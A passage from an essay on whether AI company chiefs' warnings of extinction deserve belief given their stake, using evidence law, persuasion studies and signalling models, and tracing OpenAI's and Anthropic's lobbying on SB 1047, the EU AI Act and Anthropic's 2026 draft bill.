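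Sears reasoned that without a world government, the decision falls to the great powers. If their leaders think mainly about the survival of humanity, they may agree to restrain themselves together. If they think mainly about the survival of their own nation, each nation will want to be stronger than its rivals, and fear of "the Other" will outweigh fear of the shared danger. Which view prevails depends on how stable the balance of power is, which domestic groups influence the state, and what the leaders believe. Sears applied this to attempts to control atomic energy in the 1940s, to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and to AI since 2014.

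*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) extends the argument using the history of the atomic bomb. Its author writes in a summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, that many scientists and politicians wanted international control of atomic energy, but President Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time people widely recognized the danger, states had come to rely on the weapons and stood to lose a lot by giving them up. The author thinks the same could happen with AI but is cautious about it, partly because many people expect the danger to pass once somebody has learned to make superintelligence safe.

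Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, adds that putting the nation first can be self-defeating, since a nation would hardly survive the collapse of civilization.

These scholars make a better case against talking about the nation than for talking about humanity. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, find that none of the many attempts to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded. The effect of talking about the nation is also hard to separate from the effect of rivalry between governments. Governments that distrust each other will probably talk about their rivals and refuse to cooperate, and would refuse even if they talked about something else.

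Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think national self-interest can sometimes protect everyone. The United States gave up its biological weapons to make its adversaries less likely to acquire them, and this reduced the danger worldwide. Similarly, a government that makes AI companies guard their models against Chinese spies also makes it harder for terrorists to steal them. The argument is good when applied to dangers like bioterrorism, the main subject of Amodei's Senate testimony. It is much weaker when applied to a race to build superintelligence, because each country may think the way to protect itself is to build it first.

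Hobson and Corry have a more basic doubt about who gets to speak for humanity. They fear that a small security elite could present its own interests as everyone's. The extinction statement had hundreds of signatories, but an American nonprofit wrote it, and the three chief executives ran companies based in San Francisco and London. People elsewhere had no say in choosing the "global priority".

### Can a company make the move?

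One objection to applying the theory here is that it was developed with states in mind. Hansen and Nissenbaum quote the Copenhagen School's 1998 view that the state is "still generally privileged" in security matters. The *Routledge Handbook of International Cybersecurity* notes that the school's followers mainly study official statements by heads of state, senior officials and leaders of international institutions. They can therefore miss the less visible people, inside and outside government, who do the preparatory work.

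Cybersecurity is a good precedent for treating companies as securitizing actors. During the 1990s, private corporations joined American politicians and journalists in warning of an "electronic Pearl Harbor". In 1998, the Copenhagen School judged that the Pentagon's alarm about hackers had no cascading effects on other security issues. Hansen and Nissenbaum argued in 2009 that the securitization had succeeded, citing a presidential commission, a national strategy and a NATO-backed cyber defence centre in Estonia. Private military companies are another precedent. Drawing on the political scientist Anna Leander, EuroProspects describes how these firms collect and analyse the intelligence on which governments base their view of a threat.

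The theory's origins are therefore no reason to exclude Altman, Amodei or Hassabis. But the theory assumes a contest between "us" and "them", as Hobson and Corry point out, and a warning about one's own product fits that assumption badly. Foreign rivals fit the role of "them" much better, which may be one reason why discussions of dangerous AI so easily turn to China.

A company at the source of the danger may also gain authority from the warning while avoiding blame. Hansen and Nissenbaum call presenting an issue as one that only experts can resolve "technification", and it makes a political choice look neutral. Oxford Political Review's *Private Sector Firms Are Telling the Stories* (2025) argues that the public relies on big technology companies as impartial authorities on regulating AI because these companies carry out or fund nearly all major frontier research. As for blame, Horváthová's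 *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making* (2025) borrows Alexander Campolo and Kate Crawford's term "enchanted determinism" for talk that makes AI sound both magical and impossible to resist. If even the designers cannot fully understand or control a system, it is harder to say who is responsible for what it does.

The worry about expertise is fair. OpenAI knew things about GPT-4 that no senator could check, and Altman preferred a threshold based on capabilities, which developers were best placed to measure. But he also asked for auditors independent of the companies, and many who signed the extinction statement, including Bengio, worked at universities. Developers also say, truthfully, that they do not fully understand their models.

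The charge of escaping blame fits the extinction statement, which describes the risk as coming "from AI" and mentions no developer, but not Altman's testimony, in which he said that "we, the field, the technology, the industry" might cause the harm. Announcing a danger also makes blame harder to escape later. A company whose chief executive has signed a public warning of extinction would struggle to plead that nobody saw the harm coming, as manufacturers often can when their products hurt people.

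## Should a warning count for less when the speaker profits from the danger?

A listener has good reason to give a warning less weight if the speaker profits from it, but the speaker's profit is no reason to think the danger is unreal. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis stood to gain or lose depending on whether people believed them. Courts have dealt with such speakers for centuries, and American evidence law has a rule about when a speaker's stake makes them more credible.

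### Statements against interest

Federal courts normally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside court that a party wants to use as proof. Rule 804(b)(3) of the Federal Rules of Evidence (U.S. Code, 2013) makes an exception for statements against interest by people who cannot testify, for example because they have died. It applies if a reasonable person would have made the statement only if they believed it, because it was "so contrary to the declarant's proprietary or pecuniary interest" or invited legal trouble. For example, if a shopkeeper told a friend that he owed a supplier $10,000 and then died, the supplier could use the remark in court, since people rarely say they owe money when they don't.

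The committee that drafted the rule warned that whether words are against a speaker's interest can depend on the setting. A suspect in custody who confesses and names an accomplice may want to "curry favor with the authorities", but the same confession to an acquaintance would easily qualify as against interest. In the Senate, Altman was addressing people who could regulate his company, so he had a reason to seem responsible. His 2015 blog post is closer to the confession to an acquaintance, because he did not yet have an AI company.

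The committee also wanted to include statements that expose the speaker to hatred, ridicule or disgrace. The House of Representatives removed these as too unreliable, and the Senate accepted the deletion. By that standard, an executive who risked only ridicule by warning of extinction would not be speaking against his interest.

A more basic difference is that the shopkeeper knows whether he owes money, while the executives are predicting the effects of a machine that nobody has built. An executive can be sincere about such a prediction and still be wrong. The legal rule tests whether speakers believed what they said, but their belief is good evidence only if they were in a position to know.

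### How listeners discount a speaker

In an experiment published in 1978, the psychologists Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken tested how ordinary people handle such cases. Participants in the experiment, which is described in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978), read about a small town in the American West whose main employer was polluting a river. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech supporting major changes to the company's waste disposal, even at the risk of financial trouble. Some participants learned that he had past ties to industry or to environmental groups. Some learned that his audience consisted of company workers, or of environmentalists and businesspeople who depended on tourism.

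The candidate was more persuasive when his speech went against what participants expected from his background or his audience. When the speech matched their expectations, they discounted it. They thought a candidate with an environmental background was sincere but saw the issue one-sidedly, which the researchers called a knowledge bias. They thought a candidate who told environmentalists what they wanted to hear was insincere, which the researchers called a reporting bias. In both cases, participants could explain the speech without assuming that the facts supported it.

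Critics of the AI executives usually suspect a reporting bias, meaning that the executives say whatever is good for business. A knowledge bias, meaning that they sincerely hold a skewed view, is at least as plausible. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to found AI companies, and they then spend their days with colleagues who agree. Marcus may have been right that Altman's fears were sincere, but Altman could still have overestimated the danger for this reason.

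The discount for bias is sometimes small. Wood cites a 1968 experiment by Koeske and Crano in which a speaker who said what people expected lost a little credibility but was as persuasive as a speaker they knew nothing about. Wood also suspected that if a claim is very far from what listeners already believe, they may attribute it to bias even when it goes against the speaker's interest. For many people, a warning of human extinction is probably such a claim.

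Suspicion can also wear off. Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave students articles attributed to trusted or distrusted sources. One article, about whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine, carried the name of either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. The trusted sources changed more minds at first, but four weeks later the difference had disappeared. A likely explanation is that people remember a claim for longer than they connect it with its source. Someone who dismissed Altman's warning in May 2023 as self-serving may have found it more plausible by the end of June.

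### Which way did their interest run?

Listeners can discount a speaker for self-interest only if they know what that interest is, and people disagree about what the AI executives stood to gain. The warnings went against the executives' interest if they were likely to bring regulation and frighten customers, but served it if they advertised the power of the products, attracted capital or led to rules that suited the companies. The same warning could do both, since it might make a hospital hesitate to buy a system and an investor more eager to fund it.

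Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* argues that the founders told the public their product could replace people or worse, then seemed baffled when people believed them. If so, the warnings eventually hurt the executives who made them. But that harm is evidence of their sincerity only if they expected it in 2023, and they may have misjudged the reaction.

The behaviour of other executives is better evidence of whether talk of extinction sells AI. If it reliably did, the heads of Microsoft and Nvidia would have had a strong reason to join in, and they did not. Still, a young company that needs capital and attention may gain from a claim that would only worry the shareholders of an established one. We do not know whether such claims helped OpenAI and Anthropic more than they hurt them in 2023.

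### Cheap talk

Economists have studied how much a listener can learn from a speaker with a known bias. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed a speaker who knows something the listener does not and can say anything without penalty. The listener then takes an action that affects them both. Economists call this kind of communication cheap talk.

*Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), from an MIT course, gives a simple version of the mathematics. A danger θ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the listener chooses a level of precaution *a*. The listener wants precautions to match the danger and so loses (θ − *a*)². The speaker wants somewhat more precaution and loses (θ + *b* − *a*)², where *b* is the speaker's bias.

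The speaker cannot credibly report an exact number. If listeners believed such numbers, the speaker would exaggerate, and listeners who understood this would stop believing them. But the speaker can credibly report a broad category, which with a bias of 0.1 is either "below 0.3" or "above 0.3". The listener then takes precautions equal to the midpoint of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. A speaker who knows that the danger is exactly 0.3 would like precautions of 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65. If the danger is lower, even a dishonest speaker does better by truthfully saying "below 0.3", and if it is higher, by saying "above 0.3".

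The dividing line in this example is at ½ − 2*b*, where *b* is the speaker's bias. As the bias grows, the lower category shrinks, and once the bias reaches 0.25 the listener learns nothing. Crawford and Sobel conclude more generally that a speaker can convey more information when the speaker and listener want more similar things.

AI executives share one very important interest with the public, since extinction would kill the executives too. A speaker who wants the same reaction regardless of the truth is much less credible, and in the simplest models the listener learns nothing from such a speaker. But even this speaker can sometimes make a useful comparison. In another of Wolitzky's examples, a seller who cares only about making a sale can credibly tell a buyer which of two goods is better, because the seller earns the same from either. Amodei's claim that biological weapons were the most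 urgent danger may similarly have been more informative than his general claim that AI was dangerous, unless Anthropic had more to gain from fear of one danger than of another.

### Costly signals

A message is more credible if sending it is expensive for people who don't mean it. Spence (1973) illustrated this with education in *Job Market Signaling*. In his model, some workers produce 1 unit of value for an employer and others produce 2, and employers cannot tell them apart. Education does not make workers more productive, but a unit of it costs the less able workers 1 and the more able ½, perhaps because the more able find studying easier.

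Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. The less able would have to spend 1.5 on education to earn 1 more, so they don't get it. The more able spend only 0.75 to earn the same raise, so they do. Employers can then treat the qualification as a sign of ability, even though it teaches nothing useful. If education cost both groups the same, employers would learn nothing from it.

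An executive's sacrifice is convincing only if someone who did not believe the warning would have less to gain by making it. Postponing a profitable model might qualify, because an executive who thinks the model is dangerous gains safety in return for the lost revenue, while one who thinks it is harmless gains little. Signing a 22-word statement requires very little sacrifice from either, so it is weak evidence that the signer believes the warning.

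Some cases also fall between free talk and proof. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places them on a continuum, with speakers who can lie freely at one end and speakers who can withhold information but not lie at the other. Altman's testimony was somewhere in the middle, because lying to Congress under oath is a crime, though a prosecutor would have struggled to prove that he had lied about his worst fears. Amodei's findings on biological weapons were closer to proof, since officials could in principle have asked other experts to repeat the tests.

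### A worked example with invented numbers

This example uses invented numbers to show how far a suspect motive should change a listener's mind. Before hearing a warning, the listener thinks there is a 10 percent chance of serious danger. A sincere speaker warns with probability 0.9 if the danger is real and 0.2 if it is not. A strategic speaker, who thinks only about business, warns with probability 0.6 either way.

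In a set of 1,000 hypothetical worlds, 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe. A sincere speaker warns listeners in 90 of the dangerous worlds and 180 of the safe ones. A listener who hears the warning therefore has a 90 in 270 chance, or 33 percent, of being in a dangerous world. The table gives the same calculation for other speakers.

| Speaker | Warnings in 100 dangerous worlds | Warnings in 900 safe worlds | Chance of danger after a warning |
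|---|---|---|---|
| Surely sincere | 90 | 180 | 33% |
| Equally likely to be sincere or strategic | 75 | 360 | 17% |
| Surely strategic | 60 | 540 | 10% |
| Any speaker, if warning is costly | 50 | 45 | 53% |

In the last row, the cost makes speakers less likely to warn. They do so with a probability of 0.5 if the danger is real and 0.05 if it is not. A costly warning is more convincing than the sincere speaker's free warning because it is ten times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not, while the free warning is only four and a half times as likely.

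A listener who is sure that the speaker is being strategic should go back to 10 percent, not to zero, because the warning no longer counts as evidence of danger but the speaker's motive is not evidence of safety.

In this example, the speaker is equally likely to be sincere or strategic before the warning. Strategic speakers warn 60 percent of the time and sincere ones 27 percent, so a warning should raise the listener's estimate of the chance that the speaker is strategic from 50 to 69 percent. It should also raise their estimate of the chance of danger from 10 to 17 percent. Someone could therefore reasonably come away from Altman's testimony both more worried about AI and less inclined to trust Altman.

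The result also depends heavily on the listener's initial estimate of the danger. Someone who initially put the chance of danger at one in 10,000 would raise it only to about one in 2,200 after a warning from a speaker known to be sincere. People who consider extinction by AI absurd can therefore believe the executives are sincere and still barely change their minds.

### The genetic fallacy

It is a genetic fallacy to conclude that a claim is false because the speaker gains by making it. The fallacy is judging a claim only by where it came from. *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (Klement, 2002) gives the example of a politician who takes a position on gun control because a study shows that she would otherwise lose the election. Her motive does not make the position wrong. If she had instead lost campaign contributions by taking it, we might admire her courage, but it would be a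 mistake to conclude from this that she was right. Defenders of the executives can make the same mistake when they treat evidence that the executives are sincere as evidence that the danger is real.

Klement also shows that a belief's origin is sometimes relevant to whether it is true. If someone reached a belief by a reliable method, such as looking at a nearby object in daylight, the belief is probably true. It is much harder to use a belief's origin to show that it is false. A belief that came from a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions, is not false for that reason. The origin would count against the belief only if the method were "anti-reliable", producing false beliefs more often than true ones.

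A company could be anti-reliable, meaning that its warnings would be some evidence of safety. This would happen if its managers talked about doom to make a product they knew was harmless sound powerful, but kept quiet about a real danger for fear of lawsuits, as tobacco companies did for decades. A critic who wants to make this argument about OpenAI or Anthropic needs evidence that their leaders privately thought the danger was small, but Altman's 2015 post suggests the opposite.

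The Blog of the APA's *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (2021) argues that the psychological origins of religious belief matter because there is no incontrovertible evidence for God's existence, which would make them irrelevant. One theory is that people believe because they are too quick to detect invisible agents. The same reasoning applies to warnings about AI. Nobody can demonstrate in advance whether AI will cause extinction, and most people cannot judge the technical arguments, so they depend on testimony and should care about who is giving it. Those who can follow an argument should judge it separately from the speaker. Altman's 2015 argument that a machine could wipe people out while pursuing some other goal is no better or worse because he went on to run OpenAI.

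### Agreement from people without a stake

Hinton said he left Google so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. When he signed the extinction statement, he no longer had a salary to protect, and his warning reflected badly on the field he had spent his career in. His warning is therefore much more like a statement against interest than anything Altman said to the Senate.

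In the invented example, suppose an executive is equally likely to be sincere or strategic, and an expert who is certainly sincere independently gives the same warning. The expert's warning raises the chance of danger from 17 to 48 percent. If the executive is certainly strategic, only the expert's warning counts, and it raises the chance from 10 to 33 percent. A listener who distrusts all three chief executives can therefore ignore their warnings and still have a reason to worry.

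However, this arithmetic assumes that the expert reached the conclusion independently. Hinton had spent a decade at Google, and Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had been his student. If scientists and executives all relied on the same few arguments, their agreement is much weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgments would be. Leaving a company also removes a person's incentive to misreport their views, but it doesn't correct any bias in what they know.

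For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics. While 78 percent agreed with the modest claim that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate such risks. Anyone who cites disinterested experts in support of the executives' warnings also has to count the experts who disagree.

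Field's results also offer a rough test of whether working for a company makes people exaggerate the danger. Experts rated the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Those in industry averaged 3.57 and academics averaged 3.27, so the industry experts were, if anything, slightly less worried. But there were only about 18 of them, and only a tenth of the people Field invited took part. The roughly ten safety researchers were by far the most worried, averaging 1.57. They too have an interest, since their jobs depend on other people taking the danger seriously, though many probably chose those jobs because they were already worried.

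### Experiments on who delivers the warning

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people respond differently to an extinction warning when it comes from the head of an AI company, though researchers have studied other messengers and other warnings about AI.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read that AI was good or bad for the environment, or to read nothing. The message came from either a scientist or a journalist. Participants then rated AI's environmental impact from −100 to 100. The negative message lowered their ratings by 28 points when it came from a scientist and by 30 when it came from a journalist. The positive message raised them by 20 and 21 points, respectively. The messenger clearly affected only one of the many outcomes, people's preference for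 a fridge with AI in it.

This is good evidence that a message's content can matter far more than the messenger's profession. But neither the scientist nor the journalist had an obvious financial stake in AI, so the experiment could not show how people respond to a speaker who does. The experiment was also about carbon emissions, which are much less frightening than extinction.

Field randomly assigned the experts in his survey to read one of four passages, including a warning by Stuart Russell and one by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who became an investor. The passages differed in argument as well as author, so any difference in their effects could have come from either. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that talking to the public directly about existential risk may not be a good way to mobilize people.

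Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60 percent raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, none raised it and 20 percent lowered it. The audience had chosen to come and there was no comparison group, so we cannot separate the effect of the speaker from that of the arguments. Soares was also studying an event about a book he had co-written, and he works for a nonprofit that campaigns on this danger.

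A proper test would give all participants the same warning but attribute it to Altman for some, perhaps, and to Hinton for others. Researchers would also tell some participants that such warnings attract investors and others that they bring regulation, then ask separately about the danger and the speaker. If people judge chief executives as they judged the candidate for mayor, Altman should be least persuasive to participants who were told about investors.

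## Did the companies use the warnings to shape regulation in their favour?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all tried to shape AI regulation in their favour, as large companies usually do, but mostly by asking for weaker rules. In 2023 critics had instead accused the executives of frightening legislators into passing strict rules that would shut out smaller competitors.

### The accusation

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulation, as a rule, "is acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The critics' version for AI has four steps:

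1. Warnings of catastrophe make legislators want to regulate.
2. Complying with the rules costs a small company about as much as a large one.
3. Large companies can therefore afford the rules more easily.
4. Startups and developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, give up or fall behind, and the large companies face less competition.

Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist and co-founder of Google Brain, told the *Australian Financial Review* in October 2023 that some large technology companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source", so they were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". LeCun wrote on X that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry", and that if they succeeded, a small number of companies would control AI. Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of what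 LeCun had written.

An article in The Nation had made the same charge soon after the extinction statement came out, describing Altman's proposed system as one that "just so happens to protect incumbents". According to the article, the proposal would let only companies rich enough to invest in safety develop AI, but this omits his exemption for less capable models.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the argument using the economist Bruce Yandle's idea of "Baptists and bootleggers". In the American South, Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because the bans closed their legal competitors for the day. Andreessen compared the AI chief executives to the bootleggers, saying they wanted "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors".

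Ng, Andreessen and LeCun had business interests in the matter. Ng ran a fund that created AI startups, Andreessen's firm invested in AI startups, and LeCun worked at Meta. The critics' argument can still be right, and it is easier to check than a claim about anyone's sincerity.

### Would licences have kept competitors out?

It is hard to say how much the warnings added to the demand for rules. The senators who heard Altman in May 2023 already regretted not regulating social media, and he did not mention extinction to them. A company could evidently ask for licensing without warning of extinction. Nine days after the hearing, Microsoft also proposed licences for the most powerful models, and its chief executive did not sign the extinction statement.

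The claim about costs has better support. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites cut their use of outside technology vendors by about 15 percent within a week of the European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, taking effect in 2018. Websites tended to keep the largest vendors, so the market became about 17 percent more concentrated. Google gained ground on its competitors even though it had not written the law.

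Altman's exemption would have reduced this effect, at least at first. He had said in April 2023 that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. If testing and a licence cost $5 million a year, an invented figure, a typical startup could not pay that, but it would not have to, because its models would fall below the threshold. For a company that had just spent $100 million on training, the $5 million would add only 5 percent to that cost.

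But the exemption would have protected fewer developers each year. Altman preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, and the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls quickly. If that cost halved every year, matching a $100 million model from 2023 would cost about $3 million in 2028, and small laboratories would then need licences. Altman could reply, correctly, that a model able to help design a pathogen is dangerous whoever builds it, but his promise to spare small developers would still have held only temporarily.

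The critics are most persuasive about open-weight models. Meta could have paid for any licence, but an agency might reasonably have refused to license such models at all above the threshold. A developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded, so revoking its licence would do little, and users can often remove the safeguards with a little extra training. OpenAI would have gained from a refusal, and people in the industry were already worried about open competitors. In a memo leaked twelve days before the hearing, a Google engineer had argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat" against them.

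None of this shows what Altman intended. His first call for regulation predates OpenAI, but in that 2015 post he wrote that ideal regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". When he later co-founded OpenAI, he probably counted it among the good guys.

### Altman in Europe

Eight days after he asked the Senate for licences, Altman criticized the European Union's draft AI Act in London. The *Financial Times* reported that he said OpenAI would try to comply, "but if we can't comply we will cease operating" in the EU. Thierry Breton, the EU's commissioner for the internal market, likened this to blackmail. Altman then wrote on Twitter that OpenAI had no plans to leave.

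In June 2023 Time published documents showing that OpenAI had been lobbying on the EU's AI Act since 2022. In a paper for EU officials that September, the company objected to drafts that might have put general-purpose systems in the "high-risk" category, which carries strict duties on testing, documentation and human oversight. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," it wrote, though it accepted that customers might use the model in risky ways. The version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk and gave their developers lighter duties.

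Altman's positions in Brussels and Washington were more consistent than they looked. In both places he wanted strict rules for future systems and light ones for the products OpenAI was selling. He may have believed that the danger lay in future systems, and these rules would also have cost his company the least.

The European episode does not fit the 2023 accusation well. OpenAI opposed the high-risk category, which it should have welcomed if strict rules hurt small companies most. It also wrote its paper before the release of ChatGPT and the 2023 warnings, so it was not relying on those warnings. Google and Microsoft lobbied against the same provisions. Mistral, a French startup with open-weight models, did so later in 2023 with the French government's support. These companies said very different things about extinction but wanted much the same from the EU.

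### California's SB 1047

California gave the companies a better test in 2024, with a bill that resembled part of Altman's proposal but did not require a licence. Senate Bill 1047, by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than a set amount of computing power. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut down any model still in their control. The state's attorney general could have sued a company whose model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

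| Company | Position on SB 1047 | Main argument | Had its chief executive signed the extinction statement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Congress should make such rules; the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California | Yes |
| Anthropic | Asked for amendments in July, then gave cautious support in August | Benefits of the amended bill "likely outweigh its costs" | Yes |
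| Google, including DeepMind | Opposed | The bill would burden developers and hold back innovation | Hassabis yes, Pichai no |
| Meta | Opposed | The bill would endanger open-source models | No |
| xAI | Supported by Elon Musk | AI is a potential risk to the public and needs regulation like other risky products | No |

OpenAI opposed the bill, although it was the sort of rule that critics said the company wanted. The bill exempted startups, as Altman had recommended, and Meta expected it to be a particular burden on open models. Two former OpenAI researchers, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation, but "when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it". They were right about this bill, though they were hardly neutral, having left OpenAI because they no longer trusted it to develop AI safely.

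The capture theory explains very little if it predicts both support for strict rules and opposition to them. Still, it is possible that OpenAI wanted a federal licence because it would burden competitors, and disliked a state law because it would expose OpenAI to lawsuits.

Anthropic's part is harder to judge, because it weakened the bill and then gave it more help than OpenAI, Google or Meta did. In July it asked legislators to drop a proposed new state agency and to punish companies mainly for disasters that had happened, rather than for inadequate precautions. It thought the science of AI safety was too young for detailed rules, though a year earlier Amodei had asked Congress to require tests before release. Legislators removed the agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. After these changes, Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill was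 probably worth having, but that Anthropic was not certain of this. Newsom vetoed it in September.

Musk's support for the bill is hard to explain under any of the theories, because it would have bound both his own company and OpenAI, which he was suing at the time.

### "Does not slow us down"

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 for a hearing about competition with China. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, reported that he now wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", and that he hardly spoke about AI safety, which he had discussed dozens of times in 2023. When Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican chairing the hearing, asked how harmful it would be for America to follow Europe and create a heavy-handed system of prior approval, Altman said it would be "disastrous".

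The licensing system Altman proposed in 2023 would itself have required prior approval. Cruz's question was leading, and Altman may have been rejecting only a clumsy version of the idea, but he did not defend a better one in his answer.

Altman may have changed his mind about the danger, or about whether governments could regulate well. Politics had also changed, because Republicans now controlled Congress and the White House and regarded China as the greater threat. His reversal counts against the theory that he wanted licences to protect OpenAI's lead. In 2025 OpenAI was far larger, could have afforded a licence more easily and faced stronger open-weight competitors, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, so it should have had more reason to seek protection. But the reversal also makes him look less sincere, because the models had become more powerful in the meantime.

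In March 2025 OpenAI also asked the White House to exempt companies from state AI rules if they worked voluntarily with the federal government. That August its president, Greg Brockman, became one of the main backers of Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million that opposed candidates who favoured strict state regulation. He gave his own money rather than the company's. Andreessen's firm was another main backer, two years after he had accused AI executives of wanting a cartel.

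Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed a 2025 attempt to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. In February 2026, the company gave $20 million to a group that supported candidates who favoured AI safeguards.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

In June 2026 Amodei complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was advancing far faster than political institutions could respond, and Anthropic began asking lawmakers to adopt a framework for the most advanced systems. On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been showing to congressional offices.

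The bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The laboratories could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The bill would also have overridden some state laws.

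Fifty casualties is a very low threshold compared with human extinction, but the requirement that a disaster be "imminent" is harder to meet. Amodei had warned for years that developers might not understand what their models would do, so a government that had to show that a disaster was imminent might learn of it too late.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that safety advocates were furious, with one describing themselves as "viscerally angry", and that they argued the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considered the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, proposed by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and thought Anthropic had put business interests ahead of safety. He feared that passing Anthropic's bill would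 prevent stronger laws later. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described the company as on the defensive after years as the lab best known for promoting safety.

Anthony Cimino, who led Anthropic's federal affairs team, said that congressional offices had wanted to see how the framework would look as a bill, and that the text left out some things Anthropic wanted in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quoted this explanation but objected that a draft circulated by a company becomes the starting point for negotiation. This seems right, because legislators are unlikely to expect an AI company's opening offer to be weaker than what it wants.

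This is the best evidence in the record of attempted regulatory capture, in the ordinary sense of a company writing rules to suit the companies they govern. But it differs from what Ng and LeCun had described, because a bill that made it hard to block models would have helped every frontier developer, including Meta.

### Amodei's November plan and Sacks's reply

Six weeks after the leak, on 30 November, Amodei published a much stricter plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It proposed laws built on five principles: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, a limit on using AI to build better AI, and government power to hold back dangerous models. The table compares the plan with the October bill, using passages quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier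 Essay* (2026).

| | October bill | November plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | Registered evaluators, whom the laboratories may pay | Government agencies or outside testers they license, plus evaluators with roughly an employee's access |
| When the government could act | Foreseeable, imminent risk above a set level of harm | "Unacceptable risk to the public", under a defined procedure |
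| What it could block | A model's release or use | Release, and also training and use inside the company |
| Using a new model to improve the next | Not covered | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend |
| State laws | Overrides some | States free to go further in most areas |

Amodei also wanted to keep existing liability law, so that a company that had obeyed every rule could still lose a lawsuit if it had been careless. Companies that seek regulation to protect themselves often ask instead for immunity from lawsuits if they comply.

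David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. He had already accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". When Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, Sacks said that fears about AI were "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, explained that Sacks wanted to let companies slow down by themselves and rely on product liability to discipline them, without any system of government approval.

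Sacks has a point about timing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei first proposed to slow it. If every American laboratory has to wait equally long, the leader keeps its lead. Karpf was willing to assume that Amodei's concern was genuine, but still did not want him to decide the pace. Noah (2026) argued the same week, in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, that government should regulate AI but not leave Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules.

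The plan's details fit the charge less well. The obligations would fall on frontier companies, including Anthropic, and the waiting period would most hurt whichever company had the best model to deploy. A startup with a weaker model would be largely unaffected. Amodei also accepted the liability that Sacks favoured, but wanted regulation as well.

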